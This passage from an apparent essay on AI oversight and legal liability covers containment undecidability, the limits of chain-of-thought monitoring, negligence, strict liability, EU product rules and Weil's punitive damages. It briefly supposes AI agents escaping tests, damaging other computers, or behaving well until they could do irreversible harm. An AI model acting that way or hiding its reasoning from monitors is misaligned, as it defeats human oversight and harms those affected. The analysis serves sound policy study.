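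The experiment is evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. The grandmasters applied the ideas to positions they had not seen before, which is part of understanding them, even though Schut and colleagues struggled to put the ideas into words. But the experiment had no comparison group, and the lessons may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar or useless, so nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and even after the lessons they missed more than half of the moves. An inspector without that background would probably learn much less.

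### The theorem about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that people could never guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because there is a limit to what any computer can work out. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

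No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. Suppose one could. For any program T that cannot affect the outside world, and any input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops, so we could use the algorithm to find out whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

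The proof applies to programs in general, so it rules out a perfect checker for payroll software just as it does for superintelligence. To connect it with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could simulate any program and take input as complicated as the state of the world.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objects that engineers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design even a very capable system not to run arbitrary programs.

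Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They say that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting problem, that engineers have formally verified train-scheduling software, and that approximate methods might make the error rate very small, though never zero. But they doubt that the restricted kinds of programs that engineers can verify would be much use against epidemics or poverty. CSER replies that a system can be very capable without being able to run every program. CSER has the stronger argument about the theorem itself, because a limit on checking every program does not show that any particular system is impossible to check.

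In practice, checking may still be extremely hard, as CSER acknowledges. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. They argue that developers could assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties, but would also have to guarantee that the system always stops. Today's large language models are poor candidates for this because developers set their billions of weights through training instead of assembling the models from proven parts. A proof would also need an exact definition of harm, which legislators and courts have never had to supply.

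A law that required one perfect test for all possible AI systems would be impossible to satisfy. A law could instead require evidence about a particular system and accept a small chance of error, as regulators already do with medicines.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

The chain of reasoning a language model writes before answering is often the easiest evidence to inspect. A supervisor who reads it may find a mistaken assumption, or a plan to do something the user never requested, that the answer alone would not reveal.

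Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial check, because the steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers does not train it to explain faithfully how it reached them. Written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to what models are doing, so finding nothing worrying in it is weaker evidence than it used to be that nothing is wrong. A worrying passage is still a good reason to investigate.

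While working on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote more than anyone could read. A second AI system can read it all and flag suspicious passages, but the supervisor has to know how often the second system misses them.

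## Negligence law when the harm was hard to foresee

When the checks on an AI system miss a fault and someone is injured, the most widely available claim is negligence. The injured person can succeed by showing that a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of that general kind and done more to prevent it, even if the developer did not foresee the accident. This test is hard to apply to AI because a system can fail in a way nobody has seen before, and lawyers can describe almost any such failure as either a freak event or an ordinary software malfunction.

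### The steps of a claim

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) describes a hospital that relies on an AI agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. To win a negligence claim against the agent's developer in an American state court, the patient's family must establish duty, breach, factual causation, proximate cause and damage.

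Duty means that the developer was obliged to take reasonable care towards people like the patient. A judge decides this, often before trial, and in most states foreseeability is an important factor. Published reports of similar agents making dangerous mistakes would help the family. But judges disagree about what the developer must have been able to foresee. Some ask whether its conduct created a broad class of risk. Others, including judges in New York, examine the particular facts, so the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this scheduling error. If the judge agrees, no jury will hear the case. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty and left it to juries.

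The jury then decides whether the developer breached its duty by taking too little care. Jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the precautions available, and they should consider only what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The family's lawyers would want test reports, incident logs, customer complaints and any record of a fix the company decided against. They do not have to show that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risk, although the second driver will owe far more in damages.

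Factual causation does not depend on foreseeability. The family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken proper care, which can be difficult when nobody can trace how the agent reached its decision. Engineers could rerun the agent on the records from that day, with and without the suspected fault. If it schedules the patient promptly in 95 of 100 runs without the fault but only 40 of 100 with it, the family has useful evidence, though not proof of what happened inside the system that day.

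Foreseeability matters again in proximate cause, also called scope of liability, which limits how far responsibility extends. Jurors decide whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail at this step if the type of injury, the chain of events or the person injured was unforeseeable. Scherer's worry that courts might treat a system's later learning as a superseding cause also concerns this step. Finally, the family must prove damage, and a death clearly qualifies.

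### How the harm happened, or what type of harm it was

If courts required a developer to have foreseen exactly how an accident happened, the hospital's supplier would probably escape liability, because it could argue that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the developer only had to foresee the general type of harm, the family would have a much stronger case, because anyone who sells scheduling software to hospitals can anticipate that a mistake might delay urgent surgery.

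Courts have often held that harm was foreseeable even when a strange chain of events led to it. Abungu cites two such cases. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. In *In re Guardian Casualty Co.* (1938), a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander during the taxi's removal. Abungu also cites the British case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

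A defendant may not be liable for a type of harm that was unforeseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, found that the company chartering the ship was not liable, because the evidence suggested that only fouling by oil was foreseeable. Five years later, other victims of the same fire won because they brought better evidence that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire.

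The distinction between the path and the type of harm also depends on how broadly a court defines the type. The burning of a wharf is unforeseeable if the type is fire damage, but quite foreseeable if the type is property damage. Plaintiffs will define the risk of an AI system broadly and developers narrowly, and courts have no exact rule for choosing between the two definitions.

### Abungu's case against the developers' excuse

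Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability just because an injury happened in a novel way, since they chose the designs that make it hard to predict how injuries will happen. The argument starts from abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying what goes into a component and what comes out while ignoring everything else. The designer of a coffee machine specifies water, beans and coffee, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, the developer of a large neural network specifies a goal and lets training find the rules. Simpler models, such as decision trees, would be easier to inspect, but developers reject them because they are less accurate. Developers also choose to make systems autonomous. A developer who uses reinforcement learning sets a reward but does not decide how the system will handle each situation.

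The proposed reform applies only to duty. Judges would treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent as foreseeable, without asking how it came about. Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska already presume a duty but allow policy reasons to displace it. Under the reform, only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, could displace it. Juries would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer could win by showing that it took reasonable care.

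Courts have precedent for widening the duty of care as technology changes. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a carmaker could owe a duty to people who had not bought the car from it. But Cardozo also wrote the majority opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), which limited duty. A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Abungu's category covers every plaintiff, so it is closer to the dissent, in which Judge Andrews argued that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that courts should consider foreseeability under proximate cause.

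One objection is that unpredictability comes from the nature of complex systems and not from anyone's choice. Abungu replies that more careful design could greatly reduce it. That is optimistic, since nobody has built a fully transparent system with the abilities of today's agents. But the argument does not depend on that claim, because a company that cannot make an agent predictable still chooses whether to put it in charge of operating rooms.

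Another objection, from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make people more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that such liability might encourage general caution, and that injured people would at least get a hearing. The first reply has some force for AI. Requiring a hospital agent to ask a nurse before it postpones an urgent case guards against many errors, including ones its developer never imagined.

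Abungu's proposal helps much less when the type of harm is itself new. Suppose an agent that controls an office's lighting learns that a certain flicker keeps staff alert, and after several months some staff develop a neurological illness that no doctor has seen before. Under Abungu's rule the developer owed them a duty, because an agent's malfunction caused a personal injury. The jury must still decide whether the developer was careless about a harm it could have foreseen, and whether the illness resembles that harm. If headaches from flickering light were foreseeable, the staff could argue that the headaches and the illness are both harm to the nervous system from the same source. The developer would reply that a headache and an unknown disease have little in common. If no health risk was foreseeable at all, the claim should fail, even though the developer owed the staff a duty.

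Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar Abungu discusses, would have courts take a broader view of proximate cause and hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk. That would help the staff persuade a jury that headaches and the illness are related, but liability would still require that somebody could have anticipated a risk to health.

### The argument that foreseeability cannot do the job

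Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, develop an argument from their 2020 conference paper that the law cannot treat some AI systems as foreseeable. They survey contract, tort and criminal law in several legal traditions and conclude that liability almost always presupposes someone who could recognise a danger and control it. They argue that even liability without fault requires the defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm. But learning systems can fail for reasons people would not expect. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Another labelled a school bus an ostrich after researchers made changes to the picture that were too small for a person to see.

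Victims of such failures may receive nothing if courts insist on foreseeability, but if judges stretch the concept to help them, companies cannot tell what they will owe. Erdélyi and Erdélyi expect the law to take decades to settle, and they think the uncertainty will discourage useful innovation. They reject strict liability for all AI as too punitive and would instead compensate victims through guarantee funds financed at least partly by the industry.

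Erdélyi and Erdélyi's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Nobody would have guessed that snow mattered to the classifier, but everyone who builds classifiers knows that they sometimes misclassify things. If a hospital used one to read scans and it missed a tumour, the type of harm might be foreseeable even if the reason for the error was not. Erdélyi and Erdélyi deliberately leave the case law to later research, so they do not examine how tolerant courts have been of unusual causal paths. Their argument is much stronger for cases like the office illness, where even the type of harm was unforeseeable. It also shows a real drawback of Abungu's approach, because leaving breach and proximate cause to juries means that two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same failure.

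### The Hand formula

Even when everyone agrees that a harm was foreseeable, a jury must decide how much care the defendant should have taken. Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

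Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $2 million a year (B) and would prevent an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm (L). The cost equals the expected harm (P × L) when the probability of the accident (P) is $2 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.2% a year.

| Chance of the accident in a year (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | Does the formula require the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | No |
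| 0.2% | $2 million | Turning point |
| 1% | $10 million | Yes |

If honest experts put the probability anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, either side can use the formula to support its case. Insurers' records might narrow the range for a familiar danger, such as a factory fire, but there may be no comparable record for a new AI system.

A jury could average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. If the jury gave the 1% estimate about a one-in-five chance and the 0.01% estimate the rest, the average would just reach the turning point. A juror could therefore find the developer negligent even while thinking the pessimistic expert is probably wrong. But the one-in-five weight is also a judgement, and the pessimist is likely to seem more credible after a disaster than before it.

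Testing could narrow the range only slowly. Even if each test faithfully reproduced a year of use, the developer would need about 1,500 tests without an accident to say with 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.2%. The effect of the precaution may be equally uncertain. If it would only halve the chance of the accident, it would save half as much, and the turning point would double to 0.4%.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social utility of AI, U, to the developer's side, so a court would find negligence only if P × L exceeded B + U. Some courts outside the United States already consider utility, though less formally. With a U of $5 million, the turning point in the example rises to 0.7%. Whether that is fair depends on what U includes. Any benefit lost because the precaution makes the system less useful is a real cost of taking it. But if the system would be just as useful with the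 precaution, counting its total benefits would excuse a company for carelessness merely because its product was popular.

### What courts could use instead of a probability

Judges and juries rarely have to calculate P, because they can compare what a developer did with more concrete standards, such as industry custom. If every other supplier of hospital agents requires a nurse to approve changes to urgent cases and this developer does not, the omission looks careless. Following custom is a weaker defence, as Abungu points out, because courts have held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have brought storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. AI also changes so fast that there may be no settled custom for a new type of product.

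The developer's own tests and warnings may be better evidence. A report that the agent dropped urgent patients in three trials out of 200 shows both that the company knew of the danger and roughly how common it was. A warning to customers may count as a precaution, but it also proves that the company saw the risk.

The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. It applies when such an accident does not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled its cause. The standard example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane sees the doctrine as a way to put the burden on the party with more information. That would help a family that cannot see the hospital agent's records. But nobody knows how often a carefully built agent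 makes a fatal error, so a jury may have no basis for concluding that such errors normally involve carelessness. The hospital may also have changed the agent's settings, which weakens the claim that the developer controlled the cause.

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody saw how it happened. The court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A developer that kept no logs of its agent's decisions would be in a comparable position, at least if a reasonable developer would have kept them.

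### Whether testing increases a developer's liability

Using a developer's test results as evidence against it could discourage it from testing. For example, two companies might sell similar hospital agents. The first tests its agent for a month, finds that it occasionally drops urgent patients, and releases it with a partial fix. The second runs no tests. Each is later sued by the family of a patient who died. The first family's lawyers obtain the test report and show that the company knew of the problem, but the second family has no such report to use. Rane calls this kind of problem a paradox because the people best able to foresee what an AI system will do have the least incentive to find out.

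The usual reply is that courts ask what the developer knew or should have known. Selling an untested agent to a hospital may be negligent in itself, so the second company cannot rely on its ignorance. Testing also gives the first company a chance to correct the fault and prevent the death.

However, the second family has more to prove. They must show that a reasonable company would have run a particular test, that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the company would then have prevented the death. This is fairly easy to show if the agent drops one urgent patient in 20. If it drops one in 10,000, an ordinary set of tests would probably have missed the fault, and the company can argue that testing would have made no difference. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to remain ignorant of rare failures, which may include the most catastrophic ones.

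Rane would have the law presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and that AI should not decide matters in which people could be seriously harmed. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing detailed tests, having independent experts examine the system in realistic use, releasing enough data for others to check the results, and reviewing the system again before using it for something new. Taking these steps would give a company more protection from lawsuits, to which it would otherwise be fully exposed. Rane says that the leading developers do not reveal their safety testing, but they do publish some of it in the system cards released with many new models. Those reports are selective, and a court would still need to know what the company chose not to test.

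### What the courts have decided

The chatbot cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern suicide and violence, which are familiar types of harm. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in May 2025, bears closely on Abungu's argument. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had not proved negligence. She declined to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligent in itself, because that would amount to liability without fault. Walters's difficulty was in proving breach, a step that Abungu's reform would leave unchanged. However, a trial court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Walters had suffered no physical injury.

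In the same month, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a mother could pursue most of her claims, including negligence, over her teenage son's suicide. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the company had been careless.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes lawsuits that a San Francisco court will handle together. Of the eight cases discussed in the motion to combine them, four allege negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can replace ordinary proof of carelessness. They rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. With this approach, a jury would not have to estimate how likely the harm was, but the plaintiffs may struggle to show that a chatbot's words were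 a deliberate act by the company. The order combining the cases is procedural and does not resolve these issues.

One of the eight cases concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges negligent design and failure to warn, along with product liability claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), his parents say OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it is strong evidence of breach because it suggests a precaution was already available. OpenAI mainly disputes causation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years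 before using it.

In April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a family's suit claiming that OpenAI's ChatGPT provoked a man to kill his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the claims include negligence and failure to warn. The judge was deciding whether the case overlapped too much with one in a state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so his order does not address foreseeability.

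Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise that issue more directly. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

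In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists who learn that a patient threatens a particular person may have a duty to protect that person. A therapist hears the threat directly, but a gunman's messages to a chatbot may never reach a person. The plaintiffs would therefore probably need evidence about exactly what the gunman typed, whether OpenAI's software flagged it, and whether a reasonable company would have had a person read the flagged messages.

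## Liability without fault, product defects and insurance

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* would not let a negligence claim turn into liability without fault, but legislatures and courts can impose such liability openly. If they did, the heart patient's family would still have to prove that the hospital's scheduling agent caused the death, but not that its developer had been careless.

Strict liability seems well suited to systems with capabilities nobody anticipated. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm regardless of what a jury would have concluded from the Hand formula, so it has a reason to estimate the risk and the value of precautions itself before release, when it can still act on the answer. It also has a reason to fund research into new safeguards,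 or to withhold a product that no available precaution makes safe enough.

### How foreseeability returns

American courts confine strict liability to a few categories, such as keeping wild animals, blasting and selling defective products. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) like keeping wild animals or blasting. He would have to show that it is abnormally dangerous. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often consult, an activity meets that test only if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

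Developers could argue that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and that careful engineering removes most of the danger. A plaintiff could answer that only a few companies train frontier systems, just as only a few firms blast rock to build the roads that many people drive on. The companies' own warnings may also count against them, because a company that has warned of a serious risk can hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

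Foreseeability also limits strict liability, usually to the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because the danger of blasting lies in flying rock and damaging vibrations, not in frightening mink. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), after solvent from a tannery seeped into a distant borehole. It held that even a strictly liable defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage. If courts applied strict liability to AI because it might help someone attack a power grid, the office workers whose flickering lights gave them an unknown illness could still lose.

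Product liability looks more promising, because a manufacturer is liable for an item that departs from its intended design, no matter how carefully it was made. But copies of an AI model are normally identical, so a harmful answer rarely comes from a faulty copy, and the injured person has to challenge the design. Courts in many states then consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to a negligence test. The plaintiff may not need to propose a different neural network, since a rule that a nurse must approve changes to urgent cases is also an alternative design. California and some other states let a plaintiff argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test depends less on what the maker could foresee, but consumers may not have settled expectations about a new kind of AI.

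### The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts are still working out when an AI system counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles the matter for Europe by including software in its definition of a product. An introductory recital, which DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) highlights, treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

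Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. Mark Walters's complaint about his reputation would not qualify. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of bad career advice from a language model, which would not support a claim either.

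The heart patient's family could claim for the death without proving that anyone was at fault, but they would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release, which partly answers Scherer's fear that courts would treat later learning as an intervening event that frees the developer from liability. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control. The court also considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so foreseeability still has a role, though a smaller one.

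Once the family have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes this if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Article 10(4) covers systems that are hard to understand. Suppose the developer hands over all its logs, but the experts cannot trace why the agent moved the patient down the list. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family show that what they allege is likely, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

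How much this helps will vary by country. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true, so a claim becomes much easier if the claimant has to show only that the fact is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant gains little if "likely" means more likely than not.

### When nobody could have discovered the defect

Even if the family prove a defect, the developer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

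The hospital agent might postpone urgent patients only when their records contain an unusual combination of abbreviations. Its developer would argue that no laboratory had a reliable method for finding such behaviour among the agent's billions of weights, and that 2,000 simulated cases had not revealed it.

The family could reply that scientists can discover a fault by testing a system even if they cannot read it. If the agent fails in one realistic case in 10,000, a test of 30,000 cases would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The standard is whether science could have revealed the defect, so a test counts even if the developer found it too expensive. The developer has a better argument if the fault appears once in a billion cases, or only in conditions that nobody had thought to simulate.

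The family could also point to what people learned after the agent's release. The relevant period includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control while it can still supply updates. If another hospital reported the same error two months before the patient died, the developer could not rely on what scientists knew on the day it launched the agent.

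Their third answer is that knowing of a danger in general is enough to defeat the defence, even if nobody could detect it in the particular product. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London considered claims under the old directive from people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donations carried the virus but could not tell which. The judge rejected their defence because they knew of the risk. By analogy, everyone knows that AI agents sometimes make serious mistakes. The developer would object that a named virus is a much more specific danger than "mistakes", and that accepting such a broad description would leave nothing of the defence. The English ruling does not bind courts in the EU, which will have to decide how far the analogy goes.

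Stressing how little anyone understands its system helps the developer's defence, but it also supports the family's case that technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The defence seems strongest where the danger itself is new to science, as with the office workers' illness, and weaker where a familiar injury results from a computation that is hard to understand.

National governments can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 rules, and Article 18 lets countries keep such measures. It also lets them introduce new ones for specific product categories, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could therefore try to exclude the defence for medical AI agents.

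### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order outsiders, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. If an outsider refuses, the court may impose penalties but does not presume a defect. An independent expert can examine source code or training data, initially without the opposing company seeing it, and assess whether it needs to stay secret. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that at an earlier hearing on the bill, a business federation warned that it protected trade secrets too weakly and a consumer group wanted stronger rights to information.

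Other countries were slower. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) put Spain at an early stage of transposition in late October, and Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* described an Austrian bill still in consultation. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it.

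The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A business that loses money, or a patient who wants to sue a hospital for misusing an AI agent, therefore still depends on national liability law.

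### Scherer's certification scheme

Scherer would use both negligence and strict liability. Under his "differential tort liability", a regulator would certify AI systems it considered safe, but companies could still sell systems without a certificate. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would face strict liability, and the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

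Suppose two similar agents each cause $20 million of harm a year, and victims can prove negligence for a quarter of it. A company with a certificate pays only for the proven negligence, $5 million, while one without pays the full $20 million, so the certificate is worth up to $15 million a year. The regulator can use that incentive to get companies to submit to examination without banning anything. But the incentive is weaker for companies with less to lose. A start-up with $2 million in assets would save very little by applying.

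The scheme also moves the problem of foresight from the courts to the regulator. If a certified system later shows a dangerous ability that neither its developer nor the regulator could have found, nobody was negligent and the victim receives nothing. The milder rule would then apply to some of the harms for which strict liability seemed most useful. Scherer's scheme makes sense if expert examination prevents enough accidents to justify leaving some victims uncompensated, which depends on how well the regulator can test systems.

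### Weil's damages for catastrophes

Catastrophes present a different problem, because strict liability gives a company no reason to worry about losses greater than it can pay. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) uses a model by the economist Steven Shavell to explain this "judgment-proof" problem. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, h the harm and y the company's assets. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would minimise x + p(x)h by spending until the last dollar reduced expected harm by one dollar, where −p′(x)h = 1. If its assets are less than the harm, it minimises x + p(x)y and stops spending sooner.

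For example, a company worth $50 billion might build a system that could cause $10 trillion in losses. A precaution that lowers the chance of this by one in a million is worth $10 million to society, but only $50,000 to the company, which can lose at most $50 billion.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this kind. He would make companies pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages, added to the victim's compensation, in cases of smaller but related harm. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

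Suppose releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is

0.000001 × $10 trillion = $10 million.

No court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the system will cause a lesser harm with a related cause, such as an agent that breaks out of a test and does $5 million of damage to another company's computers, and that the case will reach court. The court would add

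$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

to the compensation. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of the catastrophe. If jurors choose one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award rises to $10 billion, and if they choose one in 10 million, it falls to $100 million. Weil hopes that technical researchers can develop better ways to estimate the probability. His defenders can add that refusing to award anything also relies on an estimate, because it treats the risk as zero. But that doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular award is reasonable.

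American law would also have to change. Juries normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The $1 billion award is 200 times the $5 million in damage. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests that state legislatures could impose strict liability for specified AI harms, but a state statute cannot remove a constitutional limit. Supporters of such an award would have to persuade the courts that it is a charge for risk, not a punishment.

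A company might also concentrate on preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits. Suppose it installs a filter that halves the chance of the lesser harm, from 1% to 0.5%, without making the catastrophe any less likely. If the court knows this, it will divide by 0.005, the award will double to $2 billion, and the company will gain nothing. If the court still assumes 1%, the company's expected payment falls to $5 million although the catastrophe is as likely as before. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might have such an incentive. He replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how far preventing the lesser harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, which courts would need experts to estimate as well.

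Some catastrophes may come without a smaller harm first as a warning. For instance, a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability doesn't work well for risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. The formula doesn't either. If the chance of a related court case is one in 100,000, the award is $1 trillion, which hardly any company could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

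Many smaller developers could not pay even $1 billion. Weil's proposal, as he planned to present it at Harvard College (2026), includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge more for riskier systems. However, some states, including New York and California, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Those states would have to change their laws, and insurers would have to be willing to sell the cover.

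### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

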